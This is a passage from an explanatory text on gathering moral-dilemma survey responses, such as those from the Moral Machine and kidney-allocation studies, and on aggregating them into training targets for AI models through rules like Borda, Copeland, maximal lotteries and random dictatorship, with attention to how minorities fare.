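A session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of six features (species, number, age, fitness, status and gender), and one was entirely random. The other three features varied at random throughout. Awad and colleagues calculate that this design allows about 26 million different dilemmas, not counting the random ones. The data average fewer than two choices per dilemma and are spread very unevenly, so most dilemmas have no usable vote share. The choices can still be pooled to estimate how much each feature matters across many dilemmas.

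The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures this. It is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Suppose a car must hit either a young person or an old one, and exactly one of them is crossing legally. Suppose also that people spare the young person 90% of the time when she is crossing legally and 60% of the time when she is jaywalking. If both versions are equally common, people spare the young person 75% of the time and the old one 25%, so the AMCE of youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The Moral Machine's actual figure for age was 0.49.

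An AMCE depends on the mix of dilemmas. If the young person were jaywalking in nine out of ten of them, people would spare her 63% of the time and the AMCE would drop to 0.26, even though nobody had changed their mind. An AMCE also doesn't measure how many people prefer to save the young. A value of 0.50 could mean that three-quarters of respondents always save them, or that every respondent saves them three times out of four. A developer who wants majority answers to particular dilemmas can therefore use the AMCE only as a starting point.

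Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young conflicts with Germany's rule against distinguishing by age. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices children, but they don't conclude that the rule is wrong. Respondents' gender, age, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to the results, and none of these traits split respondents into groups with opposite preferences.

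Countries varied more. A statistical grouping of the 130 with at least 100 respondents produced three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern includes Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a strong preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

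*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses these figures to audit language models, on a scale where 0 marks the country with the weakest preference and 1 the strongest. Japan scores 0.00 on saving more lives and the United States 0.68. Japanese respondents still preferred to save more lives, but less strongly than respondents from any other country in the ranking.

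### Objections to the dilemmas

The Moral Machine did not let visitors answer that the car should ignore a feature such as gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with samples from the United States and Britain. Some participants had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. Bigman and Gray add that if the site had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

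Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording makes the third option more attractive, because only the first two contain the word "kill". The third could just as accurately have been worded as the car indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. When Bigman and Gray tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but it was still 92.6% on gender.

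In unpublished data from Awad and colleagues, 585,531 users adjusted sliders after the dilemmas to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most leaned towards saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equality, which fits the weak preferences in the original results. The slider answers clearly differed from the dilemma choices only on social status, where users had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answers.

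The dispute over age is unresolved, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider users favoured the young. Both datasets support the critics on gender. A model trained on the forced choices would learn "save the women" as the answer of a large majority, although most people would tell the car to ignore gender if given the chance.

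Another complaint is that the dilemmas are unrealistic, because visitors knew for certain who each character was and who would die, whereas a real car has only probabilities. Awad and colleagues concede this and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. They also argue that it doesn't matter how rare such crashes are, because people have to agree on the rules beforehand. That is a fair answer about rarity, but it doesn't address uncertainty, since someone who would swerve to save a child might not swerve for a shape that has a 30% chance of being one.

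### Choosing the options and the format

The problem that Bigman and Gray found affects any list of options. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, the data can't show that anyone wanted one that draws on their faith.

This happens often when a language model writes the options. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from each of 21 models and checked which values they reflected. On average, only 15% of the sets contained at least one reply that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that put security ahead of self-expression, though many people in all five countries preferred such replies. Raising the randomness of the sampling didn't reliably help. Asking a single model to write four replies "that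 represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. The same instruction would be a sensible precaution when a model drafts the possible responses to the theft dilemma.

The developer could also ask for ratings instead of choices, for example how wrong it would be to keep quiet, from 1 to 10. Ratings capture how strongly people feel, but one person's 8 may be another's 6. Ratings also reward exaggeration. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that people may misreport their views if they know their answers will shape a language model. In their mathematical model, nobody gains by lying if the system counts only which option each person favours in each case. This supports asking for plain choices, although they treat mild and strong preferences alike.

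The dilemmas can be stylised, like the Moral Machine's, or drawn from everyday life, like the Scruples anecdotes and the yes-or-no cases behind GroupNet. Stylised cases let researchers change one feature at a time and measure its effect. In an anecdote about a rude salesperson, many details vary at once, so nobody can tell which of them affected the votes. But people ask chatbots about everyday situations like this far more often than about self-driving cars with failed brakes, and a model trained only on lists of features has no examples of such questions to learn from.

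### People who can't decide

Some respondents would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed people 15 pairs of patients, with each pair needing the same kidney. The patients were described by age, drinking and number of dependents. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could instead answer "flip a coin".

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
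|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | none possible |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Nearly 30% of the answers in the second group were coin flips. Discarding them, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, doesn't give the same result as a forced choice. The more popular patient got 83% of the forced votes, but gets 89% of the second group's votes if the coin flips are discarded and 77% if they are split. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods with statistical tests. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the undecided answers would have gone to the more popular patient in a forced choice, so these people had a leaning but didn't think it should settle the matter.

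Suppose two patients need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who have to choose between them overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most prefer to flip a coin when that is an option. A model trained on the forced choices would learn that one drink a week should decide who gets the kidney.

In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared several mathematical accounts of why people are undecided. Some participants seemed to flip the coin when the patients were nearly equal, others when both had a strong claim, and no single account fitted everyone. An "undecided" button is therefore worth including, ideally with a follow-up question about the reason, because a model should behave differently when people can't tell the options apart than when they think nobody should decide on these grounds.

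### Answers that change within two weeks

People may change even a definite answer when asked again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave the same people kidney allocation cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers counted how often each person departed from their own most frequent answer.

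Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed on the case. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 participants, they changed their answers 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial cases. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. The samples are small, and more than a third of the people recruited completed too few cases to be included, but the contrast between controversial and uncontroversial cases is very clear.

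Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. People typically took eight seconds over answers that broke with their usual choice and six over the others, and they changed their minds most when their other answers implied that the two patients were almost equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for new pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of the pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Because each model had little data, agreement reached only 89% for simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule. Allowing for this, real people still differed from themselves almost as much as from one another.

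Boerstler and colleagues didn't measure how this inconsistency affects group totals, but we can estimate it roughly. If 62% of people usually favour reporting the friend, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, a single survey would find 0.62 × 0.86 + 0.38 × 0.14, or about 59%, in favour. Random wavering makes majorities look smaller but doesn't reverse them in a large sample. It reduces the accuracy of predictions about individuals more, since a model can hardly predict a person's answers better than the person repeats them. Asking some respondents the same dilemmas a week later is an inexpensive way to measure the problem.

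### How many answers each dilemma needs

If n people drawn at random from the population answer a dilemma and a share p of them say yes, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In about 95 of 100 such surveys, the population's true share lies within this distance of the result. The margin is widest on an even split:

| Votes on the dilemma | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 31 points |
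| 100 | about 10 points |
| 385 | 5 points |
| 1,067 | 3 points |
| 9,604 | 1 point |

With 100 votes, a result of 55 to 45 means true support could be from about 45% to 65%, so the developer can't tell it from a tie. The 62 to 38 result on the theft dilemma is safer because its range, roughly 52% to 72%, stays above 50%. If true support is 55%, she can rule out a tie only about half the time by surveying 385 people, because chance will often push the result nearer to 50%. To rule it out four times out of five, she needs about 780 people.

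Most datasets fall far short of this. The median Scruples anecdote has eight judgements, and if a forum's members were evenly divided between two verdicts, eight of them would split 5 to 3 or more unevenly 73% of the time. In Community Alignment, 2,582 sets of replies have ten or more annotators, enough to detect a large majority but not a narrow one. Cases with a large majority need fewer votes. Dickerson and colleagues found that only 17% of human answers went against the majority on 14 of the kidney cases from McElfresh and colleagues' work.

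A developer who can afford 10,000 answers could buy 100 each for 100 dilemmas or ten each for 1,000. Ten votes give a poor estimate for any one dilemma, but a model can learn from the pattern across many similar ones, much as the Moral Machine's researchers pooled answers across dilemmas that shared features. Testing requires more votes per dilemma, because ten are too few to check a prediction that 55% of people favor one option. A reasonable compromise is to collect a few answers on many dilemmas for training and several hundred on each of a smaller set for testing.

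She could also use active learning, in which a program chooses each person's next question based on their earlier answers, to get more information from fewer questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that its success depends on the program's assumptions and on how much people's answers vary. Answers varied so much in the kidney experiments that a program that treats every answer as reliable could easily choose the wrong follow-up questions.

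The formula assumes that each answer comes from a different person and that these people are sampled at random. A hundred answers from ten people who each judge ten similar dilemmas contain less information than answers from a hundred people. Collecting more answers also doesn't correct a skewed sample. The Moral Machine's AMCE for age has a standard error of just 0.0008, but that reflects only the chance variation in sampling people like its visitors.

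### Catching people who aren't reading

Paid respondents sometimes answer without reading the questions. If a fifth of them answer at random, true support of 62% will be measured as about 60%, and larger majorities will shrink more. Researchers therefore insert attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right. In each session, Boerstler and colleagues included two kidney patients who would lose years of life from the transplant, and discarded the whole session if the participant gave either of them the kidney.

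Stricter attention checks can exclude many more people. In their main study, Bigman and Gray used three checks, and in one of them participants had to set one slider to 15, a second to a larger number divisible by 10, and a third higher still. They excluded 647 of about 3,000 people for failing at least one check. In another of their studies, participants only had to name the previous day and say what they had eaten for breakfast, and 16 of 1,009 failed. People who fail a slider puzzle may be careless, but they may also be tired, older or less fluent in the language. Removing a fifth of a representative sample can make it unrepresentative, so the developer should compare the people she excludes with those she keeps and recalculate the weights afterwards. She should also set the exclusion rules before seeing the answers, as Bigman and Gray did, so that she can't drop people because of how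 they voted.

### When the answers go out of date

Moral views also shift over years, which is different from one person giving different answers a few days apart. Freedman (2026) imagines in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded and given their system the values of their time. Most people today would find that system repressive, and it might have slowed the changes in opinion that followed if everyone had relied on it.

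Collecting everything again each time would be expensive. Freedman proposes asking new participants a small, carefully chosen set of the original questions. The system keeps the broad dimensions along which people's preferences differ and estimates only the weight each new person gives to each one. Freedman tested this on simulated people with made-up values for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so the results don't show how fast real opinion changes. The method would also work poorly for a new moral concern that none of the original dimensions captures.

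It is hard to say how often a survey should be repeated. Ng and Kasneci still use the Moral Machine's answers from 2016 and 2017 as a benchmark because they expect differences between countries to change only over generations. That may be true of the ranking of countries, but opinions on a particular dilemma could change much faster, and in 2016 hardly any visitors had ridden in a self-driving car. A developer can check by repeating some of her dilemmas every year or two, with the same wording and a fresh sample from the same population. Both surveys contain random error, so she needs many respondents. With 385 people in each, a change of less than about seven percentage points could be due to chance.

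## Combining many votes into one target

Once the developer has a hundred answers to the theft dilemma, she has to turn them into a training target. With two options, the main decision is whether to train on all the votes or only on the majority answer. With three or more options, a standard training method can produce a target that most respondents would reject, and the developer may not notice that she has chosen an aggregation rule.

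### Majority labels and individual votes

Training on all hundred votes brings the model's probability of "yes", p, to the vote share because the votes pull in both directions. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss, each "yes" vote pushes the model's score for "yes" up in proportion to 1 − p, and each "no" vote pushes it down in proportion to p. The pushes cancel when

62(1 − p) = 38p,

which gives p = 0.62. If p starts at 0.9, the upward push is 6.2 and the downward push is 34.2, so training lowers it.

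When the single label "yes" replaces the individual votes, no term in the loss penalizes raising p, the model's probability of "yes". As p rises from 0.62 to 0.99, the loss, −log p, falls from 0.48 to 0.01, while the average loss on the individual votes rises from 0.66 to 1.76.

A model trained on majority labels won't always reach 1, because it has to handle many dilemmas with the same weights. Suppose it can't tell ten versions of the theft dilemma apart, and nine have a narrow majority for "yes" while one has a narrow majority for "no". It will learn 0.9 for all ten, although people are almost evenly divided on each. The 0.9 is the fraction of dilemmas with a "yes" majority, and a developer who reads it as a vote share will greatly overestimate support for "yes".

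Majority labels also magnify sampling error. If 52% of the population favours reporting the friend, a random sample of 100 people will show a majority against it about three times in ten. The label is then wrong, even though the sample's vote share is usually off by only a few points.

The developer can also give the model one example per dilemma, with the vote share, 0.62, as the target. The loss is again smallest at p = 0.62, but each dilemma now counts equally. Training on individual votes makes a dilemma with 500 votes count more than sixty times as much as one with eight.

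Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared several of these choices in a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, with about three raters per response. They then used LoRA to fine-tune seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways:

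| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority. It also produced more training examples, but averaging did nearly as well with only one rating per response, so the extra data probably isn't the main reason. Dropping the responses that raters disagreed on did worst, perhaps because they disagreed on about 85% of them, which left little to train on.

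However, the experiment measured toxicity rather than how closely the outputs matched a population's views. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs, and a lower score counted as better whatever the raters thought. If 40% of people find a certain joke acceptable, a model that matches the population will sometimes tell it, and will look more toxic than a model that never does. So the experiment is good evidence that disagreement between raters contains useful information, but it doesn't show which method best matches the distribution of views in a population.

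### How strongly people prefer an option

A vote records which option someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 people prefer option A by 1 unit and 40 prefer option B by 2 units. A wins the vote by 60 to 40. If the developer instead averages the strengths of these preferences, counting those for B as negative, the result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B wins.

Real votes are noisy. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for noisy choices, someone who leans towards A by d units picks A with probability

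σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Those who lean towards A by 1 unit therefore vote for it 73.1% of the time, and those who lean towards B by 2 units vote for A 11.9% of the time. A's expected vote share is 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.119, or 48.6%, so B wins narrowly. A loses its majority because its supporters care less and so vote against their preference more often. In the kidney experiments, people similarly changed their minds most when the two patients seemed almost equally deserving.

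Noisy votes are still a crude measure of how strongly people feel. If the 40 people who prefer B cared a hundred times as much, A's share would fall only to 43.9%, because they already vote for B nearly every time. If everyone answered more carefully, so that the same leanings counted as 10 and 20 units in the formula, A would get almost exactly 60%, so the winner can depend on how carefully people answer the survey.

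Averaging preference strengths avoids this problem but, like using ratings, requires a unit that means the same for everyone. A developer who doesn't trust comparisons of strength between people can reasonably count votes equally, if she accepts that 60 people with a mild preference will then outvote 40 with a strong one.

### The Bradley–Terry loss and the Borda count

To train a reward model, developers usually pool everyone's choices between pairs of responses. The model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry loss is

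L = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))),

summed over every recorded comparison. With only two options, this is the cross-entropy loss again. A split of 62 to 38 gives a difference in scores of log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, and σ(0.49) is 0.62.

With three or more options, the scores rank the options by their Borda count if people compare every pair equally often and each option's score can take any value. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof.

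1. Raising r(a) slightly changes the loss on the comparison of a with b at a rate of σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b), which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, these changes add up to zero. The predicted shares for a, summed over all its rivals, therefore equal the actual shares summed over all its rivals. The second sum, multiplied by the number of voters, is a's Borda count.
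3. Now add ½ to both sums, as if a also competed with itself. The predicted side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over every option c, including a. This function f is the same for every option.
4. Each term of f increases with t, so f does too. An option with a higher score therefore has a higher Borda count, and the reverse.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. With two points for each first place and one for each second place, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A reward model fitted to these votes ranks red first, although three of the five voters put blue first.

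Solving the equations in step 2 gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. All five voters prefer red to green, and a model with one score per colour has to score red well above green to fit this, which also puts red above blue.

Without green, blue would win by three votes to two, so a colour that nobody ranks first changes the winner. An extra option can also change the winner in the theft dilemma. Suppose the developer adds a third response, a clumsy paraphrase of "don't report the friend", and everyone ranks it just below the original wording. The 62 who favour reporting give "report" two points each, for a total of 124. The original "don't report" gets one point from each of them and two from each of the other 38, for a total of 138, and wins. Adding one inferior copy of the minority's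 answer lets that answer beat any majority smaller than two-thirds, and adding more copies can let it beat larger ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that this risk is especially serious with language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer.

The Borda count has a reasonable defence, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the result for red counterintuitive. If 51 people rank an option first and the other 49 rank it last, while everybody ranks another option first or second, many people would consider the other option the better target. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency towards compromise may partly explain why some chatbots sound like "the safe average", which a developer may or may not want. The more serious problem is that the winner can depend on how many paraphrases are in the training data, which has nothing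 to do with anyone's moral views.

### Taking majority labels first

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model. P(a, b) is then 1 if most people prefer a to b and 0 if most prefer b, so the sum of an option's shares is the number of rivals it beats. Ranking options by this number is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, and red beats green. Blue has two wins, red has one and green has none, so the reward model ranks blue first.

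Majority labels help find the majority's favourite when there are several options, but they hide the 38% when the developer wants the model to reproduce the split. This is another reason to keep the individual votes, since the developer can work out the majority labels from them later.

Blue is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The Copeland rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, but the Borda count sometimes doesn't. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if there is no Condorcet winner, the majority preferences must contain a cycle, as in Mishra's example of three model outputs. If there are no ties, this is because every option loses to at least one other. One can keep moving from an option to one that beats it, and because the list is finite, this eventually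 leads back to an earlier option.

No set of scores can correctly represent a cycle of preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. To fit these shares, each option's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or about 0.69. But the three differences always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best the reward model can do is give all three options the same score, which predicts a 50–50 split on every pair.

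The Copeland rule also produces a three-way tie here. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries instead. This rule assigns each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the resulting mixture on average in head-to-head votes. In the cycle above, each option gets a probability of one-third. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. They show that a developer can approximate the rule with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer to those of a competing model. Maximal lotteries handle cycles and irrelevant options such as green well, but on the theft dilemma the model would still answer "report" every time.

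### Reward models that score by features

The proof for the Borda count let every option have its own score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They prove that for the Bradley–Terry loss, and for a broad family of similar losses, some sets of votes will make the model fail two basic tests:

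- If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the model should output it.
- If every voter prefers a to b, the model should rank a above b.

The colour example showed how a reward model can fail the first test. Failing the second is more surprising, because a reward model that can give each option any score always passes it. An option that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda count. But when a model scores options using a limited set of features, the same weights must fit every comparison. If b beats a on some feature, and comparisons between other options push up the weight on that feature, the model can rank b above a even though no voter does.

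Training on majority labels solves the first problem but not the second. Ge and colleagues prove that no method that scores by weighted features and uses only majority preferences can always respect unanimous preferences. They design a more complicated rule, a variant of Copeland's, that solves both problems. Dong, Yu and Poupart report that Hollender and Kraiczy found in 2026 that changing how much each comparison counts in the Bradley–Terry loss can also achieve this. These theorems show that bad cases exist but not how often they occur in real data, which would matter more to a developer.

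Dong, Yu and Poupart also report a more encouraging result by Xiao and co-authors, who proved in 2025 that ordinary training does follow pairwise majorities if only one person judges each comparison. This makes sense because a pair's only label is also its majority label. Many datasets of chatbot responses come close to this condition. But following the recorded labels doesn't guarantee following the population, because when 60% of people prefer one response, a randomly chosen person will still pick the other 40% of the time.

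### Averaging 1.3 million individual models

Noothigattu and colleagues didn't pool the Moral Machine votes. They built a separate model of each voter and then combined the models, in four steps:

1. They took 18,254,285 choices between two crash outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people.
2. For each person, they fitted 23 weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls killed or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. An outcome's score for that person is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights, and the chance that the person picks one outcome over another increases with the difference in scores, much as in the Bradley–Terry model.
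3. They averaged the weights over all 1.3 million people.
4. In a crash, the car would calculate each possible outcome's score from the average weights and pick the highest. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas consulting every individual model would take far too long.

They also proved that, once step 3 is complete, the option with the highest average score is a winner under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The choice among such rules, which include the Borda count and the Copeland rule, therefore no longer matters.

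Averaging the models is itself the aggregation rule, so it determines how the votes are combined before Borda or Copeland is applied. The averaged model behaves like one imaginary voter who answers a little randomly, so by step 4 there is no real disagreement left for the two rules to treat differently. Averaging works like the mean of strengths in the earlier example, where B won with 40 supporters against 60. It also gives more influence to people whose answers follow a clear pattern, because more consistent answers produce larger weights in this kind of model.

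Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging on 3,000 dilemmas. They compared its winner with the Borda winner among choices simulated from the individual models. The winners matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the mean and the majority rarely conflicted on this dataset.

However, the test compares the averaged model with individual models that may themselves be inaccurate. The researchers estimated 23 weights for each person from an average of only about 14 choices. In simulations with ten features, models fitted to 30 choices per voter identified the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4%. The researchers acknowledge the problem and argue that much of the error cancels out in the average. They also point to a later project on distributing donated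 food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and their individual models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how this method treats minorities. They imagine a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow of length 1, the groups disagree more as the angle between the arrows grows. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all randomly drawn pairs of outcomes, and at 180 degrees they disagree on all of them. The averaged weights form an arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority wins a dispute when this averaged arrow favours the outcome the minority prefers.

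If both groups report their preferences honestly, the minority still wins less than its proportional share of the disputes. For a minority of 38%, the geometry gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 37% |
| 90° | 50% | 35% |
| 150° | 83% | 22% |
| 170° | 94% | 9% |

The minority loses most when the groups are most opposed. If the groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel, and the combined arrow points almost the same way as the majority's.

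Whether this is unfair depends on what it is compared with. If the developer instead held a majority vote on every dilemma, the 38% would win no disputes, so they do better under averaging. The finding is a strong objection for someone who thinks 38% of the people should get their way about 38% of the time, but a much weaker one for someone who accepts majority rule.

### Strategic reporting

The minority's position gets worse if people know how the system works and misreport their preferences to influence it. Feffer and colleagues treat this as a game in which each group reports an arrow and wants the average to point as close as possible to its true preference. They prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can move the average exactly to its own preference by exaggerating in the direction opposite to the minority's report. The majority's greater numbers always let it cancel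 out the minority.

In a pure equilibrium, each group gives a definite report and neither could do better by changing only its own. If the average differed from the majority's true preference, the majority could do better by changing its report. At any pure equilibrium, the average therefore matches the majority's true preference exactly, and the minority wins no disputes. A 38% minority at an angle of 90 degrees would go from winning 35% of disputes to winning none.

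For a minority with a share α of the population, a pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). For a 38% minority, the limit is about 142°. Above that angle, the groups would keep changing their reports in response to each other, so there is no stable outcome to predict.

The model makes the demanding assumptions that people report their weights directly instead of answering dilemmas, and that they know the other group's size and views. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't have to coordinate their lies, but one voter among 1.3 million has almost no effect on the average and so has little reason to work out a clever lie. Visitors to the Moral Machine were also looking at pictures of crashes on a research website, and nothing suggested that their answers would control a car. Strategic answers would be a more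 realistic worry if a company announced that a survey would decide how its chatbot handles abortion, because campaign groups could then tell their members how to answer.

If the developer takes the median of all voters' values for each feature instead of averaging the groups' values, voters gain nothing by lying, at least in this simple model. But when everyone in a group has the same weights, the median is always the majority's value, so the minority loses every dispute even if everyone is honest.

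### Ways of protecting minorities

#### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship, a rule economists have long known, picks one person at random and follows that person's preference. It is proportional, since the 38% get their way 38% of the time. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a person's answer matters only if she is picked.

On a two-option dilemma, a model that has learned p = 0.62 and samples its answers in proportion to its probabilities does the same thing as the random rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this to whole sets of dilemmas. They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons benefits or harms each person, on average, exactly as much as the random rule would, provided that people's preferences are weighted sums of features and the model is asked the same questions in use as in training.

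This seems to contradict *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shows that training on human feedback can produce a model that always gives the response just over half of people prefer, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse its answer. The two papers differ in what happens after the reward model has learned its scores. A developer typically trains the language model to get high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to the old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. If the model started at 50–50 on the theft dilemma, it will answer "report" 62% of the time at β = 1, 92% at β = 5 and 99% at β = 10. Kim and colleagues consider the case where β grows without limit. So even if a developer keeps every vote in the data and fits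 the reward model perfectly, the last stage of training can still produce a model that rarely or never gives the minority's answer.

An obvious objection to random dictatorship is that it leaves too much to chance. Two workers who ask about the same theft could get opposite advice for reasons unrelated to their situations, and if 5% of respondents gave a cruel answer, the model would give it to one user in twenty. The rule also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the possible benefit when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. They found no cases this extreme in their data on kidneys, food donations, chatbot responses and the Moral Machine, and the loss there was limited.

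#### Proportional methods

With more than two options, a random dictatorship requires the developer to know how many people put each option first, and pairwise comparisons may not reveal this. Suppose half of the population ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie, and half of the population puts A first. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pairwise vote is still a tie, but nobody puts A first.

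Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first choices are compatible with the recorded comparisons, and build a model whose probabilities stay close to those shares. An option can't be the first choice of more people than prefer it to any particular rival. In the colour example, this limits red to 40%, blue to 60% and green to zero. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares. Other votes may leave a wide range of possible shares. Their method guarantees each group at least some fraction of its proportional influence and limits how much a group can gain by lying. The developer can also adjust the method to give more weight to the Condorcet winner.

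The rules give quite different targets for the same five voters:

| Rule | Target for the model |
|---|---|
| Borda count (Bradley–Terry loss on pooled votes) | red |
| Copeland rule (majority labels first) | blue |
| Maximal lottery | blue |
| Random dictatorship | blue 60% of the time, red 40% |

Kim and colleagues' method needs no information about who belongs to which group, which is useful when a dataset contains only anonymous comparisons. But it uses only people's first choices, so an option that everyone ranks second gets no credit. A developer who is still designing her survey can get proportional results more easily by asking people directly for their favourite among all the options.

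#### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose setting a minimum for how well the model must serve each person, then maximising the total benefit within those limits. For instance, the minimum could be that nobody does worse than they would if the model answered at random. In effect, the method gives people who would otherwise fall below the minimum just enough extra weight to reach it.

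This can't help on a single dilemma. The 62 are worse off than under a coin flip if the model answers "report" less than half the time, and the 38 are worse off if it does so more than half the time, so the rule allows only a coin flip. The method becomes useful over many dilemmas, because someone who loses on theft may win on promises or privacy.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on the preferences of 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Some people did worse than they would have with random answers when the researchers simply maximised the total benefit, used ordinary training on pooled comparisons, or used random dictatorship. Setting a minimum benefit kept everyone above that level, but the average benefit fell as the researchers raised the minimum, mostly because of the trade-offs needed to accommodate a small number of people. The method also relies on comparing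 how strongly different people hold their preferences, and it may reward those who exaggerate their losses. It protects only the people whose preferences are in the data, which in the theft dilemma probably leaves out the friend and the owner of the till.

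## Fixing the measure of success before training

After choosing an aggregation rule, the developer has to decide how to measure whether the model has learned what she wanted. The measure has to fit her aim, whether the model is meant to give the majority answer, the split of votes or one person's vote. Before training, she should write down the measure she will use, the dilemmas and people the test will include, and the score that would mean failure.

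### The accuracy ceiling

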